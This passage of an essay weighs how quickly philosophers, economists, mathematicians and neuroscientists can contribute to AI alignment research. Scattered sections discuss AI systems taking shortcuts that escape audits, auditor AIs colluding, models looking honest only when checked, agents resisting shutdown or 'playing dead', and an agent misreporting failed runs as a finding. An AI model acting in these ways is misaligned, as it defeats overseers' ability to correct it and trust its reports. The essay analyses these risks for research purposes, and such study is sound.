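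The results of Yu and colleagues can be reconciled with the pivot penalty, because Hill and colleagues' main measure covers the early part of a move. It compares each paper with its author's previous three years of work, so a philosopher who had published only on alignment for three years would no longer count as pivoting. The penalty also appeared when they compared each paper with everything its author had written before, but that comparison mixes recent arrivals with people who moved long ago, so it cannot show whether the penalty shrinks with time.

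Hill and colleagues name longer-run shifts as a key area for future work. They ask whether a researcher whose first attempt fails should give up or stay and build expertise in the new area. Their data can't answer this, and the philosopher's mentor faces a similar question after the philosopher's disappointing first project.

### What carries over to alignment

The gap in the evidence matters a great deal on some timelines and hardly at all on others. Suppose that B, from the earlier example, loses 40% of her output by changing field, by analogy with the 40% drop in the chance of a hit. If the loss is permanent, she produces 0.9 units a year to A's one, so she produces less in total than A over any horizon. If the loss ends two years after ramp-up, whether she produces more than A depends on how much time is left.

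| Mean horizon (years) | A | B, permanent loss | B, two-year loss | B, no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 9.51 | 6.67 | 10.31 | 11.11 |

With a mean of ten years, which of them is the better recruit depends on whether B recovers. With a mean of three, A is well ahead in every case. All the figures that include a loss probably understate B's value somewhat, because people who were still learning wrote many of the papers behind the 40% figure, and the formula already counts her work during that period as zero.

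Treating citations as a measure of value is the weakest step in this calculation. An alignment result can be useful without many citations, for example if it leads a company to change how it trains a model or to abandon a safeguard that does not work. However, the pivot penalty also appears in measures closer to practical use. Patents are 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than papers with the smallest. Inventors face a penalty too. Judging by how share prices move when a patent is issued, the patents with the largest pivots are worth 29% less than those with the smallest. Investors have little reason to care about an inventor's standing in a discipline, so academics' bias against outsiders is unlikely to explain this difference in value.

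The best reason to expect a smaller penalty in alignment is that the field is young. The pivot penalty has grown steeper over the past five decades, which fits the idea that newcomers have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. A newcomer to alignment can read much of the important work on a topic in a few weeks, and existing researchers have worked on some questions for only a few years.

But the pandemic is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. COVID-19 was new, but people who already knew virology still had an advantage because most of the relevant knowledge was older than the disease. People who already know machine learning have the same kind of advantage in experimental alignment research. The youth of the field should help the philosopher most on questions that neither machine learning nor philosophy has settled, such as what it would mean for an AI system to intend something,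 and least when she has to find out why a training run failed.

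## Contributions that need little or no machine-learning fluency

So far we have used a single ramp-up time of three years for the philosopher. But r in the formula depends on the task as well as the person, because it is the time she needs to learn what the task requires that she does not already know. If her task involves no experiments, she can skip most of the training in programming and experimental work, though she still has to read the literature, learn the threat models and find people who will listen.

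Suppose this cuts her ramp-up to six months, the same as the engineer's, and she still produces 1.5 units a year. With a mean horizon of three years, she is then worth 3.81 units and the engineer 2.54. Her 50% lead is the same at any horizon, because both lose the same share of their time to learning. But her work could still go unused, which would lower her value just as failing to become productive would. The cases below therefore need to show both how soon the result came and who used it.

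There is at least room for contributions that need little machine-learning fluency. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) divides the making of an AI system into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. Machine-learning researchers concentrate on training and testing, while the first two stages depend on mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others. If a company wants its content recommender to benefit users but measures benefit by the time they spend on the platform, the system can score well by keeping them angry or addicted, and better engineering at the training stage would only make it more effective at doing so.

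### Philosophers on shutdown and good behaviour

Philosophical writing is most certain to be used when a company trains its models on it. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026. Askell was its main author, and Carlsmith wrote substantial parts. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. People who draft such documents have to answer questions that don't require a training run, such as what honesty rules out short of lying, or when respect for a user's choices should give way to concern for the user's welfare.

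But the drafters need to know how a model will respond to what they write, such as whether a rule meant for one situation will also change its behavior in others. They learn this by observing models alongside the people who train them. Askell had also been publishing on alignment for nearly seven years when the constitution appeared, so the constitution is poor evidence of what a philosopher can contribute in their first year.

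The philosophy fellowship that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, ran in 2023 is a better test of speed. CAIS's *About Us* explains that it turned to philosophers because the field's concepts were still imprecise and philosophers are trained to clarify concepts. Between 20 February and 24 October 2023, CAIS announced 13 papers by fellows and their co-authors, nine as drafts and four as journal articles. It counted 18 in all, including forthcoming papers. The fellows also received $50,000 for a workshop to bring together conceptual and technical researchers, and set up a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

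Philosophers can evidently produce alignment papers within months. It is harder to establish whether anyone has used them, because the announcements list drafts, opinion pieces and radio appearances but not who built on the papers.

Elliott Thornley's work is the easiest to trace from argument to experiment. Many people in the field expected capable agents to maximise expected utility, because "coherence theorems" supposedly show that others can exploit any agent that does not. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each trade around the circle and end up with the option it started with and less money. In February 2023 Thornley, a philosopher who had worked on population ethics, argued in *There are No Coherence Theorems* that no theorem proves the general claim. His objection concerns an axiom called completeness, which requires an agent to be able to compare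 any two options. An agent that violates completeness, because it lacks a preference between some options, can still avoid exploitation if it chooses carefully.

In October Thornley followed this with three theorems on why it is hard to design a useful agent that neither resists nor seeks its own shutdown. Together, the two drafts suggested designing an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown, so that it has less reason to interfere with the button. In 2024, Thornley and four co-authors tested a version of this idea by training simple agents in small simulated worlds.

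The first draft came within months, needed no machine-learning fluency and corrected a belief that mattered to the field. Running the first experiment took about another year and a half and required collaborators. The experiment used agents in small simulated worlds, which are very different from language models, so it did not give developers enough evidence to adopt the design. The case is encouraging for recruiting philosophers, but it is one of the best from a selected group.

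### Economists on delegation

An economist can say something about supervising AI systems with very little new training. Suppose a company audits a random share q of the tasks it gives to an AI system. The system gains g from every shortcut that escapes notice and loses L from every one that an auditor catches. Taking the shortcut pays if

(1 − q) × g > q × L

so the company has to audit at least g / (g + L) of the tasks to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, one task in ten is enough. The economist could go on to auditors who make mistakes, or auditors that are themselves AI systems and might collude with the one they check.

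Economists need help checking two of this toy model's assumptions, because both are claims about real AI systems that algebra cannot test. The first is that the system weighs gains against losses in this way. The second is that it cannot tell which tasks the company will audit. If it can tell, the company could audit half of all tasks and still deter nothing in the other half.

Funders have started to pay economists to work on alignment. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, launched in July 2025 and issued separate calls to different disciplines, including UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025). My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* summarises the call and lists the subjects from most theoretical to most empirical, with economic theory third, after cryptography and computational complexity. Grants typically range from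 £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

Early in 2026 the fund announced its first 60 grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one that went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, who work on mechanism and information design, the economics of rules, incentives and who has what information. They plan to model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs result. They will also study "memory design". A developer can make an AI system forget last week's negotiation, which an employer cannot do with an employee, so theories built for people leave out a set of tools.

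That is a real gap, and economists of this standing are well placed to fill it, but there are no results to judge yet. The fund made its first grants more than half a year after it launched, about as long as the ramp-up this kind of work was supposed to avoid.

Some work on delegation is already finished, but much of it comes from computer scientists who learned game theory. Levine describes a result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer about people who send AI agents to play a game on their behalf. If two companies' agents bargain and sometimes carry out damaging threats, the companies might do better to have their agents treat some harmless act as the threat, so that the bargaining runs as before without the damage. Oesterheld and Conitzer characterise changes of this kind that leave no company worse off, without anyone having to predict how the agents will play. An economist entering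 the field therefore competes with people who know the same theory and can also program.

### A geometer and singular learning theory

Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, spent most of his career on geometry, proving results about minimal surfaces and the lengths of closed paths on curved spaces. During the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship he worked on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed over about two decades. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics with assumptions weak enough that we can use it to learn something non-trivial about neural networks.

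It matters for alignment because, as *You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out, two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in quite different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. One might have learned to be honest and the other to look honest when someone is checking. Researchers would like to know which of the two a training process tends to produce.

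Two adjustable numbers, a and b, each between −1 and 1, are enough to show the central idea. Suppose one model's error is a² + b², which is zero only when both numbers are zero. Another model's error is a²b², which is zero whenever either number is zero, so its perfect settings form a cross instead of a single point. About 0.008% of all possible settings give the first model an error below 0.0001, compared with 5.6% for the second. A random choice of settings is therefore about 700 times as likely to be nearly perfect for the second model.

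The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly that share shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. It is 1 for the first model and ½ for the second. In classical statistics, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are full of places like the cross, where many settings do the same thing, and λ can be much lower there. Models with such places are called singular.

If a solution has an average error of L over n training examples, a Bayesian learner judges it by its free energy, which is approximately

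free energy = n × L + λ × log n + smaller terms

and the learner favours solutions with lower free energy. If two solutions fit equally well but one has a λ of 10 and the other a λ of 12, then after a million examples the learner favours the simpler one by a factor of about a trillion. The more complicated solution wins only if its average error is lower by more than about 0.00003. More data makes that easier, since the first term grows faster than the second.

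PIBBSS reports that Liokumovich derived the constant term of this expansion and extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting distribution for Bayesian learning, to singular models. The constant term matters most when data are scarce or when two solutions have the same fit and the same λ. None of this work requires training a network, and a geometer already knows much of the mathematics it needs.

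It is less clear whether anyone has used the result. Yevgeny Liokumovich lists two AI safety papers on his web page, and neither comes from this project. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a theorem on a closely related subject, the link between λ and how briefly a singular model can describe data, but that is not evidence that either work drew on the other.

The theory as a whole does have users. *Patterning* (2026) proposes choosing training data that raise the λ of an unwanted solution while leaving the wanted one alone, so that the learner shifts towards the wanted one. In the Alignment Project's questions on learning theory, UK AISI suggests tracking λ to map when training produces one kind of solution or another. The gap between theory and practice is serious, because companies train networks by gradient descent, which corrects errors step by step, and not by Bayesian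 inference. Only experiments can show how far gradient descent favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner.

Liokumovich had also contributed before the fellowship. In January 2024, in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna asked whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will still accept it in a slightly different setting. They treated shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. For agents that are nearly optimal at a known goal, they proved that a small enough change in the setting raises the upper limit on the average time to shutdown by no more than one step. The proof fails if the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. They also bounded how fast safety can decline when a language model's inputs change slightly. They acknowledged that nearly optimal agents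 for real-world goals are extremely unlikely ever to exist, which limits the theorems about such agents.

By autumn 2026 Liokumovich was teaching a graduate course on mathematics for AI safety and taking on doctoral students in the subject. This work may matter more than his theorems. According to the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*, there are no formal prerequisites, and students are expected to aim for a project with a novel contribution by the end of a single term. His path suggests that an established mathematician can get results within months, though there is no record of when he first began thinking about alignment. Murfet's path was slower. He told AXRP in May 2024 that his group had been studying singular learning theory for three or four years and had turned to alignment only more recently. According to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he left academia in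 early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, which works on AI safety.

Some of the open problems need even less machine learning. Levine's survey is meant for mathematicians with no experience of AI safety, and one of its problems concerns programs that can read each other's source code. Two such programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so a defector can't exploit it. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Applied to the statement "both programs cooperate", the theorem yields a proof, so both cooperate even though each one's condition depends on the other's choice.

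The open problem is to work out how long such proofs have to be, so that a designer can know how much computing the method needs. AI agents that could read each other this way might also collude against the people they work for. It is uncertain how soon the result will apply to current agents, because they are neural networks, and another agent could read all their weights and still be unable to prove much about what they will do.

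### Human judges and methods from neuroscience

The best-known invitation to outsiders is the 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Askell, both then at OpenAI. It discusses a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question that is too hard for a person to settle alone, and a human judge picks the winner. Debate helps only if people can recognise a true argument more easily than a clever false one. That depends on the judges' biases and patience and on how the rules guide them, all of which psychologists know how to study.

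Irving and Askell proposed starting with debate experiments in which people play every role, including those of the AI systems, partly because the language models of the time could not sustain a serious debate. A psychologist could design such a study immediately, since it involves no neural network. Models can now argue at length, and experiments that use them more closely resemble the AI debates that matter. A psychologist would still design the study, but someone else has to run the models and make sure that they argue to win.

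The question is still current. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) by July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI says that many of the questions in the Alignment Project's agenda concern debate and related methods. Researchers also cannot easily save money by using language models as the judges. Four philosophers, including the CAIS fellow Jacqueline Harding, argued in 2023 that language models cannot replace human participants in research.

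Neuroscientists have a different advantage, since some of their methods work on artificial networks almost unchanged. In one method, researchers show a subject many stimuli, measure how much the brain's responses to each pair differ, and test which theory predicts those differences. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) used a variant of this method on language models. They put 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts about what lies nearby in the night sky, and looked for a map of the sky in the models' internal activity.

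In six of the seven models, two mathematicians could predict the position of an object in the sky that they had held out, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees at best. Comparing distances then helped them decide whether the models arrange the sky as a sphere or as a flat chart. The two arrangements are hard to tell apart because they share most of their structure, but the one coordinate specific to the flat chart explained nothing. A neuroscientist would know this method and its pitfalls from long practice, but the mathematicians worked without one, and an AI agent wrote and analysed the experiments.

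Alignment researchers can therefore use methods from other fields without the people who know them best. A neuroscientist adds valuable judgement about when a method misleads, but that judgement tends to be used only once someone has an experiment to show.

### Where work without experiments goes wrong

A common worry about conceptual work is that it addresses an imaginary AI system. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines whether power is useful for so many goals that AI agents will tend to seek it, but acknowledges that real agents might have values that make them disinclined to. Those values depend on how companies train the agents, and neither decision theory nor an economist's model of deterrence can reveal what they are.

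OpenAI's reason to fund such work anyway, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, is that it would still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale. This is sensible insurance, but its value depends on timelines. Ideas meant for some other kind of AI will have been of little use if today's methods produce a superhuman researcher in 2027, but they could be among the few that still apply if progress stalls and people have to find new methods. So even work that newcomers can contribute to quickly is sometimes a bet on longer timelines.

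An outsider who reads the field's arguments carefully can catch errors that insiders have stopped noticing, and does not need the newest model to do it. Some beliefs in the field went largely unexamined for years. According to Transformer, an influential forum endorsed one of them, the claim that AIs will be "rational agents", without enough support. Thornley criticized a closely related claim.

Good work can also go unread. An engineer who gets most of the field's news from forums and social media may never see an excellent article in a philosophy journal. The simplest remedy is to find someone who would use the work before starting it. Philosophers inside a company have such colleagues by default, and an outside scholar can ask a particular team which question it would most like answered. Levine's list of problems does some of this for mathematicians, though stating an important problem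 doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the solution.

Even tasks without experiments require knowledge of the field. Liokumovich's course is for people who like theorems, but it spends a week on how companies train language models and another on how attackers get around the models' safeguards. This is far less than fluency in machine learning and closer to what an economist who studies banks needs to know about banking.

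Theoretical work takes less time to prepare for, but some of that saving may be lost because projects take longer. MATS tells applicants to its theory track that theoretical work usually takes longer to produce results than empirical work, and it expects many fellows to continue after the programme ends. If timelines are short, a philosopher who is ready in six months but then needs two years to finish a project is not much better off than one who spends those two years learning.

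Researchers who contribute proofs also face competition from AI. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI will "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. The more precisely a problem is stated, the better it suits an AI system. People are likely to keep an advantage for longer in deciding which definition of "shutdown" or "goal" is worth using in a proof.

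Finally, there are few jobs. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times story, profiles Mike Winer, who left a promising career in physics in 2024 for the Alignment Research Center. The centre employs eight people. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first 60 grants, so at most about 7.5% succeeded. PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, offer two-year postdoctoral posts in mathematics for AI safety, at CAD $70,000–90,000 a year according to PrincInt.

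But this kind of work often doesn't require a new job. Bergemann is still at Yale and Liokumovich is still at Toronto. A tenured philosopher could spend a sabbatical on alignment, keep her salary, and return to her work on practical reasoning if nothing comes of it. She would be as likely to fail as if she had left her job, but she and any funder would lose much less.

### Pairing an outsider with an experimenter

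Many of these cases stall because the person who made a claim cannot run the test it needs. One answer is to pair that person with an experimenter. The outsider supplies the question and says what each possible result would mean, and the experimenter builds and runs the test. Thornley's move from theorems to trained agents followed this pattern. On the shutdown paper, Liokumovich worked with a MATS scholar and a researcher at Google DeepMind, who knew which theorems would be worth having.

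Pairing takes up the experimenter's time, which has to be subtracted from the outsider's contribution. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example, who produces one unit a year alone, gives half of each week to the philosopher's question. If the joint project yields 0.8 units a year, the philosopher has added 0.3, because the engineer would have produced 0.5 in that time anyway. For the philosopher to add the 1.5 units a year of the earlier example, the project would have to yield 2, four times what the engineer would have produced alone. A permanent partnership on an ordinary project almost certainly would not meet that standard, though a brief consultation that redirects six months of someone else's work could.

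The new Mathematical AI Safety Institute is about to try this with mathematicians on a larger scale. Jacob Tsimerman announced in July that he would work on safety at OpenAI, because he thought a machine-learning lab was the best place for him to do it (BetaKit, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). He became the institute's scientific director in September. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who build the most advanced models (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). It has $10 million in initial funding. Its first research semester starts in January 2027 (Jackson, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*), so by that summer there should be some evidence of what a few months of close contact can do.

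Pairing fails when no experimenter is available. After the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship, the organisers listed more technical support for experiments as one of the improvements they needed to make. Pairing can also fail when the experimenter lacks access to the right model. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art systems.

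A collaboration can also fail less obviously, when the question changes with every result. If an experiment takes ten minutes and the philosopher meets her partner once a week, the partner will make hundreds of small decisions between meetings about what to measure and which odd results to chase. By the end, the project may be good but no longer test her claim. She may not notice, because she can't tell a real effect from a bug. Her partner may not notice either, because he thought the claim was simpler than it was. This could be one reason knowing some machine learning helped fellows in the first PIBBSS round.

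### Which tasks need what

Researchers need machine-learning skill themselves, rather than a collaborator who has it, when a task often requires looking at a result before choosing the next step. The table sorts tasks on that basis. The placings are judgements based on a few cases, and a task can move if AI tools take over the experimental part.

| What the entrant needs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field, but no fluency | Criticising arguments about what AI systems will want; proving theorems about agents or about learning; modelling incentives for oversight; studies of debate with people in every role |
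| A collaborator who has the fluency | Testing a shutdown proposal on trained agents; checking whether a model responds to audits as an economist predicts; applying a method from neuroscience to a network's activity; studies of human judges with AI debaters; writing the principles that a company trains its model on |
| Fluency of their own | Exploratory interpretability; developing training methods; finding out why a training run failed; building safeguards and testing them against a model that tries to evade them |

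The philosopher can work out which row her project belongs in by trying to write down, before she approaches anyone, which result would make her give up her claim. If no experiment could produce such a result, the project belongs in the first row, and she should ask who would act differently if she turned out to be right. If she can describe the experiment on a page, she needs a partner for a few weeks to run it. If she can't describe it until she has seen what the model does, she will have to learn to run it herself or choose another project.

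## How AI tools change what a newcomer must learn

The philosopher may no longer need a human partner to run her experiment. An AI agent, a model that writes code, runs it and fixes what breaks, can build the test she describes and return results the same day. That should shorten her path to a first result. But agents also do much of the work that newcomers used to prove themselves with, so a newcomer now needs more skill to add anything to what agents produce.

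### Experiments without a programmer

The night-sky study is a good example of the shorter path, since an AI agent wrote and analysed the two mathematicians' experiments. Researchers from another field can evidently get experimental results about neural networks this way. The study is weaker evidence that the philosopher could do the same, because one of the mathematicians, Liokumovich, had been publishing on alignment since January 2024, and a mathematician can check more of the analysis than the philosopher can.

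Software developers report a similar change. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. The most common answer, given by 45%, was that they did familiar work faster, but 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach. The respondents could already program, though, and they were assessing their own abilities.

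The consultants Wiles and colleagues studied were more like the philosopher. They had no technical training and used AI for data-science tasks. According to the summary in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), AI gave them technical abilities that disappeared when they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

AI tools that help a newcomer only while she uses them might be enough, since nobody will take them away in the middle of a project. But she still has to decide whether to believe the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these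 failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A newcomer who had asked for that experiment could have had a wrong first result very quickly.

### Finishing a task and learning the skill

Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised experiment to test whether people learn a skill while AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several processes at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding bugs, the skills people need to check AI-written code.

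The group with AI took about 23 minutes on average and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 26 people with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. But the group with AI scored lower on the quiz, averaging 50% against 67% according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The difference given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is still large. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

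One of the pilot studies may be more relevant to someone who has never programmed. It had 20 participants, and several of those without AI got stuck on basic Python, such as formatting text. Only 60% of the group without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the group with AI. AI saved a significant amount of time in this pilot, but it lowered quiz scores by 1.7 standard deviations. That is more than twice the drop of 0.74 in the main study, for which Shen and Tamkin added hints on basic Python. The philosopher would have trouble with basic Python at every step, so AI would probably help her finish more than it helped the main study's participants, but also reduce her learning more. However, 20 people are too few to establish this, and small pilots often exaggerate effects.

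How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
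| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. If their approach explains the difference, the philosopher can use AI and still learn, though it would take slightly longer. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts. Anthropic does not claim that the approach caused the scores.

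The study lasted about an hour per person, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study didn't measure what participants would know after six months. More than half of them had been coding for at least seven years. The assistant was far weaker than the agents of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people who don't have to compose questions think less about the problem.

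Longer studies give the pattern some support. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate performance while their later ability without it stays flat or falls, though the effects vary widely with how people use it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building web pages, and those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. It also cites evidence that people may not notice their own skills decaying. The philosopher could therefore believe her training was on schedule when it was not.

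Her mentor might not notice either. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one of them has learned to do it, as Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person seem to admit those who learned. Supervision matters because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

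A fellowship could easily adapt this by asking each applicant, in conversation, to explain one surprising number in their own project. That would test whether the applicant understands the result, which now matters more than writing code from memory. Scores on MATS's standard coding test had essentially no relation to how well its fellows later performed.

### Newcomers who never catch up

A commenter on Multiplier's recruitment post, from about March 2026, made the more pessimistic claim about AI tools, guessing that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the following year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability". The commenter expected AI to beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

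The commenter calls the threshold "intelligence escape velocity", which suggests a race between two rates of improvement. Suppose that AI today is as good at research as a person with one year of training, and that each year it improves as much as a person does in two. A newcomer with no training starts behind and falls further behind every year, while one with the equivalent of five years' training stays ahead for four years. A senior academic's judgement might provide such a head start if it carries over to alignment. The figure of one half is therefore a guess about newcomers' starting points as well as about AI, and the commenter offered no data on either.

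One reply was that research is the wrong measure, because people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research. On this view, most of it comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake, and from building tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. The commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. But someone who cannot contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, who would gain nothing from working with them, and that slows down the rest of a career.

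Another reply was that recruitment attracts very able people who already use AI to improve themselves, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful, especially when models can fill the gaps. The commenter agreed about the five years but worried that the newcomer's job will soon be to manage a group of AI agents, and that an agent could do this too unless the newcomer has some minimum knowledge of AI safety.

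For the philosopher, this last exchange matters more than the figure of one half. It implies that she should spend her first months learning what the field is trying to prevent and why earlier ideas failed, and let agents handle more of the programming. Most courses would teach her in nearly the reverse order.

A person can be worse than AI at research and still improve the outcome. Suppose that 20 of every 100 experiments an agent runs have a serious flaw. A reviewer who catches half of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects one in ten of the sound ones leaves 72 sound experiments and 10 flawed ones. The share of flawed results drops from 20% to about 12%, and the eight sound experiments she rejected take little effort to repeat. She may be able to do this even if she couldn't run any of the experiments herself. But she doesn't help if she accepts everything, or if another AI system catches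 the same flaws. The low quiz scores of the people who delegated all their code, and the wide gap on finding bugs, are worrying because a reviewer has to be able to find flaws.

### What people still add

The hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed in late 2025 already saw the skill expected of newcomers rising. Some teams at leading AI companies said their processes had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features unaided. Senior engineers get much more out of these agents than juniors because they notice when the code is badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accept the bad code, and someone has to rewrite it later.

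The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and would value people with research taste and strategic judgement, and people who can direct AI systems. Most technical organisations also expected Connectors, who start research agendas, to become more valuable. According to a reply in the comments, AI companies still want Iterators, who run experiments on existing agendas, but admit that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years. They are now looking for something between the two types, or for Iterators with extreme research taste.

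This may not favour the philosopher, even though she looks more like a Connector than an Iterator. The seniors who do well with agents are senior engineers, and on a software project she would be one of the juniors who accept bad code. The forecast about Connectors is also uncertain. When a reader asked how well the predictions from MATS's 2024 interviews had held up, the answer was that nobody had formally checked.

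If AI takes over routine work, the field may also produce fewer senior researchers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* makes this argument about software companies, where juniors used to learn by fixing bugs and building simple features. On long timelines, an alignment organisation that hires no juniors today could be short of supervisors in five years, which would make an experienced academic who can already supervise research more useful. The shortage would come too late to matter if timelines are only a year or two.

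Epoch AI's tests give a more current picture of what agents still lack. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that in November none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In a round of tests published in October, the best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge a person's work. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but included so much information that the chart didn't get its point across.

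An experienced scholar has practised much of what these models do badly. Philosophers and economists learn to turn a broad question into one they can answer, and to leave out whatever does not help the reader. But the test uses the standard of Epoch's own employees, who know the subject well. The philosopher might not meet that standard after six months either, so a mentor choosing between her and an agent would want to know which is further from it.

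Another Epoch test covers AI research itself. Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. Alignment researchers have particular reason to worry about output tailored to a grader, since a model that produces it might also produce experiments that merely look convincing.

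These weaknesses may not last long. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task from its staff-work test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. If a newcomer trains for two years in skills that agents lack today, agents could have those skills by the time the training ends.

### Which disciplines gain

AI can now do much of the slow work of proof for mathematicians and other theorists. If a theorist spends 60% of her time on proofs and 40% on deciding what to prove and what it means, an AI that made proofs instant would let her do two and a half times as much. But the same AI would supply proofs to anyone who can state the theorem, so her advantage over an engineer would rest entirely on choosing what to prove and understanding what it means.

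Results from 2026 give little reason to expect proofs to remain human work for longer than code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-open problems. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch's capabilities index.

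A mathematician who enters alignment mainly to prove theorems is in a weak position compared with one who can tell when a theorem assumes too much. An AI system might now quickly prove something like Liokumovich's shutdown theorems, but someone still has to ask whether any real system resembles the nearly optimal agents in them, and which weaker assumption is worth trying next.

The same results may persuade some mathematicians, especially early in their careers, to leave academic mathematics. People who already expect to leave should be much cheaper to recruit than the contented scientists Myers studied, because they give up less by moving. But many of them could go into finance or software instead, and more applicants would not mean more mentors. Whatever pushes them out of mathematics would also make their training less useful in alignment, so recruiters should be cautious about assuming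 that a sudden supply of excellent provers is good value for money.

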